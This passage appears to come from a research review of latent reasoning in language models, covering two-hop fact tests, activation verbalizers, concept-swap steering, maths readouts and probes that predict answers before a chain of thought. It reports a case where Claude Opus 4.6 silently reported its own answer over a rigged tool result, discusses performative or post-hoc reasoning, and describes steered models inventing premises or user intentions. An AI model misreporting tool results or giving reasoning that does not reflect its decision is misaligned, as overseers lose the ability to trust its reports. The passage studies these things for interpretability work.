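Testing models on invented facts removes most shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples (for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing). For 450 of the couples, the models also trained on two-hop questions with both direct and step-by-step answers. For another 243, they learned only the separate facts. The models could recall these facts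 and combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order in which models store facts doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. Order could matter because a forward pass goes through the layers only once. If a model looks up Russ's wife in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds her name too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second ones, and it still failed.

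The same models could combine two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and often when only one was invented. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can reason silently, but that tests can overstate or understate this ability. Real facts allow shortcuts, while facts learned in a brief fine-tuning may be harder to combine than facts that appeared many times in training.

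More recent models do much better on real facts that their training text is unlikely to connect. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The 60% was achieved by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which provide no useful information but give the model more token positions to compute with. Without them, Gemini scored 46%. On three-hop questions, it scored 34% with the added numbers and 18% without them. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini results remain somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off its written reasoning. The test counted any reply that returned reasoning as wrong, but it could not rule out reasoning that the service failed to return.

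### An entity can be present and unused

If the bridge entity's appearance in a reading meant that the model had used it, it should appear more often when the model answers correctly. Biran and colleagues compared questions models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts. They took the activation at the last token of the first hop, such as "Imagine", and had the same model describe it without any training. They inserted the activation at every possible layer and generated three descriptions each time. Pooling these descriptions raises the rates here too, but the pooling was the same for right and wrong answers, so the comparison between them is fair.

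| Model | Bridge entity found, right answers | Bridge entity found, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56% | 41% |
| Llama-2-13B | 49% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46% | 46% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia-12B | 73% | 61% |

For Llama-3-8B, finding the bridge entity gave no indication of whether the answer was right, but the readings first found it earlier for right answers (layer 8.9 on average) than for wrong ones (layer 11.9). Biran and colleagues suggest that models sometimes work out the entity after the layers that could have used it. They tested this by copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token, which gives the model more layers to finish the computation. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit, since a user would not know which layers to choose,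 but it suggests that many models computed useful information too late to apply it.

Balesni and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B to produce the missing step. They added an objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, using the logit lens as one of two measures. The model still could not combine the invented facts. If the training put the entity at layer 10, the later layers did not use it.

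A model can also depend on a representation for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The Jacobian lens showed the name of the language about equally often whether the model had to name it, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a switch into another language. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. A method that read "Spanish" from the activations would have been correct in all four tasks, but the model depended on that representation in only two of them.

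### Replacing the middle step

Pepper and colleagues did not test whether Llama used the entities they found, for example by replacing Plato with Dante and checking for "Florence". Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude models. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the unstated step is "spider". The Jacobian lens supplies a vector for each token, and the researchers used the vectors for "spider" and "ant" to change the activation $h$:

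$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V$ contains the two vectors, $c$ gives the amount of each in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the spider vector is $(1, 0, 0)$, the ant vector is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the activation is $(5, 1, 3)$. Then $c$ is $(5, 1)$, swapping gives $(1, 5)$, and the new activation is $(1, 5, 3)$. The third number, which stands for everything else in the activation, stays the same. When the spider and ant amounts were swapped in Claude's activations, Claude answered "6" instead of "8".

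On 50 two-hop prompts, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category, the matching answer became the model's first choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is strong evidence that the models used the unstated step on many of these prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the swap inserts the answer directly, which could happen if the ant vector contains some "6". They swapped the answers themselves at different depths. If the ant vector worked by inserting "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier.

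Another experiment further weakens the objection. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the same swap produced the right answer for China each time. A vector that carried only one answer could not do this. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed most often where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. Readings may therefore give some indication of whether the model uses a concept, at least when they measure how strongly the concept is represented. However, the concept was stated in these prompts, so the model did not have to infer it.

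The part of an activation that reveals the middle step may also differ from the part the model uses. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each unstated step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this vector into a part that a few Jacobian lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed in later layers. An adapter receives the whole activation, so it could name Plato from the remainder, which has little effect on the answer by itself.

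Gong and colleagues swapped concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, the model Pepper and colleagues studied. They paired prompts with the same question about different concepts, then replaced one concept with the other in the activations. The table gives their results with the Jacobian lens.

| Change to the activation | New answer in top ten | Old answer still in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 45.5% | 17.2% |
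| Add the new concept only | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Remove the old concept only | 4.0% | 33.1% |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 3.6% | 89.6% |

Adding the new concept brought its answer into the top ten about 11 times as often as adding a random vector did. Removing the old concept usually pushed the old answer out of the top ten, as one would expect if the model had been using that concept. But the random vectors control only for additions, so some of that drop could come from damage that removing any direction would cause. Reaching the top ten is also easier than becoming the model's first choice.

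More than half the full replacements failed to bring the new answer into the top ten. The model may have used a shortcut on those prompts, or the vectors may have represented the concepts poorly. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not represent the intermediate step their prompts imply. One could run the same swap on TwoHopFact questions where the adapter found the bridge entity and on those where it did not. If the swap worked equally often in both groups, detecting the entity would not indicate whether the model had used it.

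## Reading a calculation done without written steps

A maths problem can have several unstated steps, and more than one route may lead to the answer, whereas a two-hop question has a single unstated step that researchers know in advance. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLA descriptions reveal the route a model takes when it must answer immediately. They concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

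Hu and Greenblatt used 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 from American middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools. Ten served as examples in the prompt, which left 897. The prompt asks for only the answer and states each problem five times, which makes the models slightly more accurate. They took the activation at the last token before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and had the verbalizer describe it. They chose this token because most of the calculation seems to happen there. Cutting this token off from the later layers of the tokens between it and the problem had little effect.

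Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded descriptions from the released NLAs for Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. They judged whether each description revealed the problem, the method, the intermediate values, the model's output, the correct answer, a coherent line of reasoning to the output and, for wrong outputs, the mistake behind it. The copies agreed almost perfectly about outputs and correct answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was only 0.59 for intermediate values and 0.52 for mistakes, so the results on those two points are rough.

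### Results on the easiest problems

Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. A model may not attempt a calculation that is too hard for it, leaving no calculation to read. Hu and Greenblatt therefore focused on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45.

| What the description does | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
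|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Makes clear which number is the output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B were much worse. Even for Gemma and Llama, the figures in the first and third rows are generous, because a description often lists several numbers and methods, and a grader can pick the ones that fit. (The next section discusses what we can learn about guessing from such lists.) Only about one in six right answers came with something like a chain of thought.

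The gap between right and wrong answers has two possible explanations. The models may reason more coherently when they get the answer right, or the verbalizer may recover the problem and the output from the activation and fill in the steps itself, which is easier when the output is correct. The gap remains among the Gemma descriptions that made the output clear, where 90% of those before right answers at least hinted at some reasoning, compared with 46% of those before wrong ones. It is therefore not explained by right outputs being easier to identify from the descriptions.

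The verbalizer may not be the cause of some low scores, because Gemma may often not have computed an answer by the layer the NLA reads. Hu and Greenblatt trained linear probes, on rather little data, to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80% of the time. At the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always predicting "1", which is right 35% of the time.

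### The slope problem

One of the best descriptions came from Gemma on this problem: what is the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5)? The usual method divides the difference in height by the horizontal difference:

$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1} = \frac{-5 - 9}{-1 - 6} = \frac{-14}{-7} = \frac{14}{7} = 2$$

Gemma answered 2. The description contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some noise, such as "1.5".

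The formula is weak evidence, since any text about slopes would suggest it. The value 14/7 is much stronger evidence, because the description never mentions the two points, and a verbalizer that had recovered only the answer, 2, could just as well have written 4/2 or 10/5. All three items also appeared when Hu and Greenblatt changed the examples in the prompt and stated the problem only once, and each appeared several times at nearby layers. The activation probably contained either 14/7 or enough about the two points for the verbalizer to calculate it. The description alone can't show which, because a verbalizer may recover more of a problem than it writes down.

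A description that gives the right formula also doesn't show that Gemma used it. Hu and Greenblatt raise this doubt about another good description, for the number of diagonals of an octagon, which gave the formula $n(n-3)/2$ and the answer, 20. Gemma may have remembered the 20 and recalled the formula alongside it. This is slightly less likely given that Gemma can evaluate the formula for $n = 8$ when asked to, and that the formula appeared in the descriptions at layer 38, one layer before the answer. But the description at layer 37 called the number of diagonals "a known mathematical fact", as one would expect if Gemma had remembered it.

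### An oracle that invents the solution

Hu and Greenblatt also tried an activation oracle on Qwen3-8B. They had Qwen fill its reasoning with a string of x's before answering, then gave the oracle the activations from the x's. The question that worked best was "What is the model computing? Show each step," and close variants worked much worse.

The oracle's answers were clearer than the NLA descriptions and scored somewhat better, but many were fluent solutions to the wrong problem. In one case, a school with 128 students had to form teams of at most eight, and Qwen correctly answered that it needed 16. The oracle wrote that the model was dividing 32 people into groups of eight, checked that 8 × 4 = 32, and concluded that there were four groups. The operation and the group size are right, but the number of students and the answer are wrong. The graders gave this solution the top mark for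 coherence because it is internally consistent, although it does not lead to 16. None of the five graders reasoned before grading it. The same was true for about 15% of the oracle's problems, compared with 2–3% for Gemma and Llama, so the oracle's scores are probably too high.

Such inventions are harder to spot when the answer happens to match. Asked how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, Qwen correctly answered 105. The oracle described pairing eight people into four couples and gave the correct formula:

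$$\frac{8!}{2^4 \times 4!} = \frac{40{,}320}{384} = 105$$

Qwen may have done this calculation, but the oracle would give the same answer if it had only detected a pairing problem with eight members and solved it itself.

When Hu and Greenblatt also gave the oracle the activations from the problem text, it reliably produced good solutions with the right answer. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen's answer was badly wrong, and in those cases it can't have been describing the calculation behind Qwen's answer. It had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it. This is a form of text inversion, and it is hard to notice when testing only on problems the target model gets right.

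### Errors larger than the differences between problems

An NLA's description can be checked in a way an oracle's answer can't, because it is used to reconstruct the activation. If two problems differ only in one number and the reconstructions are accurate enough to tell their activations apart, the descriptions must carry some information about that number. Hu and Greenblatt found that the reconstructions are too inaccurate to support this argument.

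The first test compared each NLA with a baseline that always guesses the average activation for the whole set of problems, as the usual score does. Qwen's NLA did worse than this baseline. The second test varied the price in a single problem, about how many 24-cent cans of soup one can buy for a dollar. All three NLAs did worse than the average over the variants, so the fraction of variance explained was below zero.

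A negative score does not mean that an NLA ignores the price. Suppose a single number represents each activation, and two prices give 0.9 and 1.1. The average, 1.0, misses each by 0.1. If the reconstructions are 1.2 and 1.4, each misses by 0.3, so the score is

$$1 - \frac{0.3^2}{0.1^2} = -8$$

The reconstructions still preserve the difference between the two prices, but a much larger constant error obscures it. To look for such differences, Hu and Greenblatt compared each reconstruction with its original activation and with the activations for other prices. Gemma's reconstructions were clearly closer to their originals, Llama's were only slightly closer, and Qwen's were no closer.

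Even Gemma's description of the soup problem mentions a dollar divided by 25 cents, when the price is 24. Gemma might have rounded the price to make the division easier, in which case the description reflects its actual method. The verbalizer might also have replaced an unusual price with a common one. The reconstructions are too noisy for the score to show which happened.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake descriptions after seeing only the problem statements and some real descriptions as examples. A single fake usually reconstructed the activation less accurately than the real description, but the best of ten did equally well. Picking the best requires access to the activation, which slightly favours the fakes. Still, the test shows that a description can match the NLA's reconstruction accuracy without any information about how the model solved the problem.

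Hu and Greenblatt speculate that better reconstruction might be enough to reveal the reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing later found some evidence against this. Their descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method for a maths problem while reconstruction kept improving. In their test, Qwen3-8B answered 4,913 problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, without written steps. The test is lenient, since a verbalizer could pass by recognising the type of problem and naming the usual technique.

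### Steering away from a mistake

A description that reveals why a model went wrong would be especially useful. Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers across the whole set came with a description that identified a mistake and convincingly explained the output.

The better of the two concerned the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, because 65 and 63 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, which is the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, and Gemma seemed to have mistaken the problem for a more familiar one.

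Hu and Greenblatt then edited the description, replacing the references to Carmichael numbers and pseudoprimes with references to powers of two that have composite neighbours. They converted both versions into activations and steered Gemma with the difference, and Gemma answered 6.

A control showed that this is much weaker confirmation than it looks. When Hu and Greenblatt steered Gemma on the same problem with vectors made for other problems, 17% of those vectors also corrected the answer. The result was similar across 65 problems whose descriptions contained what looked like a mistake or an irrelevant idea. Steering with a problem's own vector corrected 11 of the 65, and steering with a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10.

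If the edits had worked by removing the mistakes, a problem's own vector should have done much better than an unrelated one, such as one about the golden ratio, but the results differed by only one problem in 65. The vectors also mostly pointed in different directions, so they did not share a general tendency to correct errors. Hu and Greenblatt think almost any disturbance can be enough to push Gemma to the right answer. That is plausible if the right answer was already close to being chosen. On the easiest problems, 24% of the descriptions before Gemma's wrong answers mentioned the correct answer.

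The test does not show that the descriptions were wrong about the mistakes. Many of the 65 were weak candidates because they mentioned something irrelevant without explaining the output, so the 65 could still include a few real successes. The Carmichael explanation may well be true, but the evidence for it is that it fits the number 561, which one can see without an NLA. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer. Gemma, asked to invent descriptions from the same information, mentioned Carmichael numbers in three out of ten.

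The second convincing description failed even the first test. Gemma had to find the largest integer $x$ for which $(12 - x) \div 3x$ is a non-negative integer. It answered 4 instead of 12, and the description suggested that Gemma was looking for the largest $x$ for which $3x$ divides 12. Steering with an edited description changed the first token of Gemma's answer, but the full answer was still wrong. Hu and Greenblatt tried the ten best candidates with Llama and sometimes changed the answer, but never to the correct one.

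A more demanding test would edit in a different mistake and check whether the model gives the wrong answer that mistake implies. An arbitrary change might well lead a model to the correct answer, but it is unlikely to produce a specific wrong one.

### A rhyme planned in advance

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test closer to this on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written any of that second line, the NLA description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

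They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description, and used the difference $d$ between the two reconstructions to change the activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

$\alpha$ sets the steering strength relative to the length of the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, lines ending in "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku test used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located this kind of planning.

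Disturbing the model at random might have removed "rabbit", but it probably wouldn't have produced "mouse" and "house" so often. However, both words were in the edited description, so the vector may have made Opus more likely to write them whether or not it had a plan, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a plan in Haiku without using an NLA, which makes a plan in Opus more likely.

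The experiment with rewards for even numbers avoids the objection, because the edit changed only "reward" to "penalty" and put no new number into the description. The user had asked for an odd number, but Opus almost always gave an even one. Steering at a single token of the prompt made it give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, and all its answers were still numbers. The corrected maths answers failed this kind of comparison. However, the rate of even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

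### The answer computed before the tool replied

In another case, a user gave Opus a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the question, stored it, and later used it instead of the tool's answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

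They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends with 91" active across the original problem before the tool had run. When Opus wrote its answer, its attention drew on both the stored answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the stored one. The graph and the NLA are very different methods, so their agreement is good evidence that the early calculation took place and influenced the answer. Altering the stored answer and seeing the reply change would have given stronger evidence. The graph does not test the interpretation of the references to deception.

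Opus 4.6 also gave wrong answers to some problems that it had solved correctly in writing. It would calculate 24 several times but keep answering 48, in increasingly frustrated language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this "answer thrashing", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also covers it, along with the misreported tool results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer from its training data, and used NLAs to investigate. A reading would have to show where the 48 came from, since the written steps account only for the 24. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would take evidence from outside the readings, such as a training example with the wrong answer.

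### Why these cases went better

The rhyme was easier to read than a calculation because "rabbit" is one idea, and a description that captures the general subject of a couplet is likely to include it. A calculation depends on exact numbers, which NLA descriptions often get wrong. The answer 491 is also exact, but Opus stored it well before using it, so the researchers could look for it at many tokens and give more weight to claims that recurred. Hu and Greenblatt graded the description of only one token, at a layer where the calculation may have been unfinished.

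The models also differ greatly in ability. Opus 4.6 can do a three-digit sum without writing anything down, whereas Gemma and Llama failed on more than four-fifths of the competition problems. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because even small models can do some arithmetic without written steps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B directly answered 69% of 12,000 simpler problems, each of which required it to work out one value to find another unless it found a shortcut.

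Šekrst and Geld point out that each of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies has support from a method other than the NLA. But the only evidence for most of the maths descriptions was that a grader found them plausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a few cases to illustrate what NLAs can do, while Hu and Greenblatt graded every problem in a set. Hu and Greenblatt's results would also look much better if they had published only the slope problem. The case studies show that an NLA can find a plan or calculation the model didn't write down, but not how often it does. Hu and Greenblatt would like to see their evaluation run on NLAs for the most capable models, which would give the first measure of how often this works on a model like Opus.

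## Telling reasoning from guessing

In both the octagon problem and the Republic question, the model may have reached the right answer without using a middle step. If so, the answer counts as a guess even though it is right.

A reading of "Plato" shows that the model reasoned only if three conditions hold. First, the name must be recoverable before the model settles on its answer. Second, replacing Plato with Dante must change the answer to match. Third, the reader must name the middle step much less often when the model guesses, because otherwise a hit doesn't help distinguish reasoning from guessing.

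By the same standard, an answer is a guess if no change to any intermediate result would affect it. Researchers can't try every change, so they need questions designed to reveal guesses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) replaces the first item in two-hop questions with one that leads to a different middle step. The base model still gave the original answer on 7.9% of the questions, so those answers probably didn't depend on the middle step. The test misses some guesses, because a model could switch to "Florence" by direct association if the question named the Divine Comedy instead of The Republic.

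Another option is to use a task with a known chance level. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a prompt gives three people's birth years, names another person born in the same year as each, and asks when one of those others was born. A random choice among the three years is right a third of the time. No model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reliably did better, so almost all of such a model's right answers are lucky guesses.

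When a model does beat chance, its accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often it reasoned. Suppose it reasons on a share $r$ of the questions, always correctly, and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = r + \frac{1-r}{3}$$

An accuracy of 60% gives $r = 0.4$, so two-thirds of the right answers came from reasoning. The formula does not say which ones.

### Cases that blur the line

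A model can recall a memorised answer and the middle step together. A reader then finds both in the activations, although neither produced the other. A model can also reach the answer without being able to state the middle step. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents in different languages, one of which supplied the middle step. In up to 33% of cases, a model failed to give the middle step when asked for it but still answered the whole question correctly. It may have taken a shortcut or used information it could not report separately.

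A model can also narrow the answer down to a few candidates and pick one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found signs of this in Llama-3-8B on questions with up to four hops. They had the model describe its own activations, without training it to do so, on questions it answered correctly. On four-hop questions, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question, and the first intermediate step at layer 5.6, at the last token of the subject. A strict step-by-step calculation would produce them in the opposite order. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related names at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the order stayed the same when they filtered out doubtful ones. They did not see this reversal on two-hop questions.

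Narrowing can involve some reasoning. Suppose a model works out only that the author of The Republic was an ancient Greek, then picks the most likely city. The intermediate result "ancient Greek" contributed to the answer "Athens", even though the model never identified Plato. Asking how far each intermediate result narrowed the choice makes more sense than putting such an answer in a single category.

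NLA descriptions of maths problems often list several numbers. These might be the model's candidate answers, or they might reflect the verbalizer's uncertainty about what the activation contains. One check is to compare the list with the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. If the description lists four numbers and the model gives one of them a probability of 95%, the other three are unlikely to be candidates when the model answers. They could still be intermediate values or candidates that the model discarded earlier.

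Sometimes a model fixes its answer first and justifies it afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* gives an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered "Yes" to both the question and its reverse, and gave reasoning for each answer, though both can't be right. But an answer fixed before the written reasoning is not necessarily a guess, because the model may have worked it out silently.

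Finally, a model may compute the correct middle step and not use it. Meng and colleagues found that in up to 18% of cases, models answered both parts of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong. A reader that named the middle step in such a case might describe the activation accurately and still mislead a user about where the answer came from.

### What a hit is worth

Suppose a reader names the middle step in 91% of reasoned answers and 30% of guessed ones, and that reasoning and guessing are equally likely beforehand. Out of 200 answers, 100 are reasoned and produce 91 hits, and 100 are guessed and produce 30. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model reasoned, given a hit:

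$$P(\text{reasoned} \mid \text{hit}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.91}{0.5 \times 0.91 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = \frac{91}{121} \approx 75\%$$

For a miss, the figures are 9 reasoned answers and 70 guessed ones:

$$P(\text{reasoned} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{9}{79} \approx 11\%$$

The result depends on how common reasoning is. If only 10% of answers are reasoned, a hit raises the probability to just 25%.

The 91% is the two-hop detection rate that Pepper and colleagues reported, while the 30% is only an assumption. The 91% also comes from questions that the model answered correctly, not from answers that anyone had shown to be reasoned. Some of them may have been guesses, and the more there were, the higher the hit rate on guesses must have been. Let $g$ be the share of guesses among those answers and $f$ the hit rate on them. Even if the reader never missed a reasoned answer, the overall rate could not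 exceed

$$(1 - g) + g f$$

If half the answers were guesses and the reader named the middle step in 30% of those guesses ($f$ = 30%), it could name the step in at most 65% of all answers. To reach 91%, it would have to name the step in at least 82% of the guesses. Naming the step would then raise the probability that the model had reasoned from 50% to at most 55%. With an overall rate of 91%, $f$ could be 30% only if at most about 13% of the answers were guesses.

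No published study seems to have measured this rate on confirmed guesses. The nearest figures come from Biran and colleagues, who compared right answers with wrong ones. In their readings at the last token of the question, the difference was largest for Pythia-12B, where the middle step appeared for 66% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. If we treat the right answers as reasoned and the wrong ones as guessed, a hit raises a 50% probability of reasoning to 61%. For Llama-3-70B, the rate was 46% in both groups, so a hit would not change the probability. But wrong answers are a poor substitute for guesses, because a model may find the middle step and fail at the next one. The rate on real guesses could therefore be lower.

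One could measure this directly by running a reader on the correct answers of a model that performs at chance, as on the birth-year task. The middle step in that task is one of the people mentioned in the prompt, so the reader would have to avoid counting names that appear there.

Failing to detect an intermediate answer can be misleading too. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* also tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts of the form "The person who wrote [title] died in". At the point where the author should appear, the logit lens ranked the author's name among the top ten tokens at most 0.1% of the time, at every layer from 8 to 26. The model still answered 27% of these questions correctly. It may have guessed those answers, or it may have represented the author in a form that the lens could not detect.

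### Answers settled before the reasoning

Other methods give clearer evidence of when a model settles on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

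- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model had committed to, or replied "N/A".

Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did no better than chance. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation.

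On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could name an answer. On the harder questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The table shows the average difference between the rate at which each method's accuracy rose and the rate for the monitor. A value near 0 means the two accuracies rose at about the same rate.

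| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easier questions "performative". The figures for GPT-OSS suggest that some of its reasoning on the harder questions was performative too. But part of the difference arises because the monitor is instructed to reply "N/A" until the text commits to an answer, even if the text has already made one answer likely. An early answer also isn't necessarily a guess, since on a recall question the model may have learned the answer in training.

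In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as common in these responses as in the others (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). When a model writes that it is reconsidering, it is therefore more likely to be actually uncertain. However, for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, while for GPT-OSS they tended to come before them.

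A confident prediction can also change. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer, so the written reasoning seems to have affected the answer in this case.

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict its final answer before it writes any reasoning. They gave five small instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism. For each task, they used 500 training examples to average the activations at the prompt's last token separately for "yes" and "no" answers, and took the difference between the two averages as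 a probe. On 500 new examples, the probe predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 for anachronisms and 0.81 to 0.96 for questions about sports. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction while the models wrote their reasoning. This flipped more than half of the answers that had been correct, and always worked better than steering in a random direction at right angles to the probe. Random steering generally levelled off at around 50%, as expected if it reduced the model to chance. In some flipped cases, the model invented a false premise to support the new answer, and in others it drew a conclusion that did not follow from the true premises it had stated.

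Cox and colleagues argue that a model needs intact reasoning to invent suitable premises, so the steering must have changed the answer itself and not just damaged the model. That fits some of their cases. But of the 200 examples they used to check their classifier's consistency, it had labeled 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Damage may therefore have caused many of the flipped answers.

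Their test of the written reasoning also suggests that a model can lean strongly toward an answer early on and still change it to follow the text. When they replaced a correct chain of thought with "...", models usually kept their answer. When they replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer, Qwen-2.5-7B switched on 78% of the anachronism questions they tried, even though the probe had predicted its answers on that task almost perfectly.

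The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed the answers barely more than the random control did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they write.

Models may decide whether to use a tool before they start reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks in which a model must decide whether to call an available tool. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it later recovered to nearly 1. More than 80% of the probe's early predictions matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning.

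At the highest strengths tested, steering flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language models judged transcripts in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. They agreed on a category for 58 of these cases, and classed 53 of the 58 as inventing facts or user intentions to support the call.

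The probe may partly detect features of the prompt that determine the right decision, such as whether a tool suits the request. The flips also do not show that the activation at the end of the prompt would have been enough to decide the outcome, because both groups of researchers kept steering while the models wrote. Changing only that activation would test this better.

### Faithful, invented and backward reasoning

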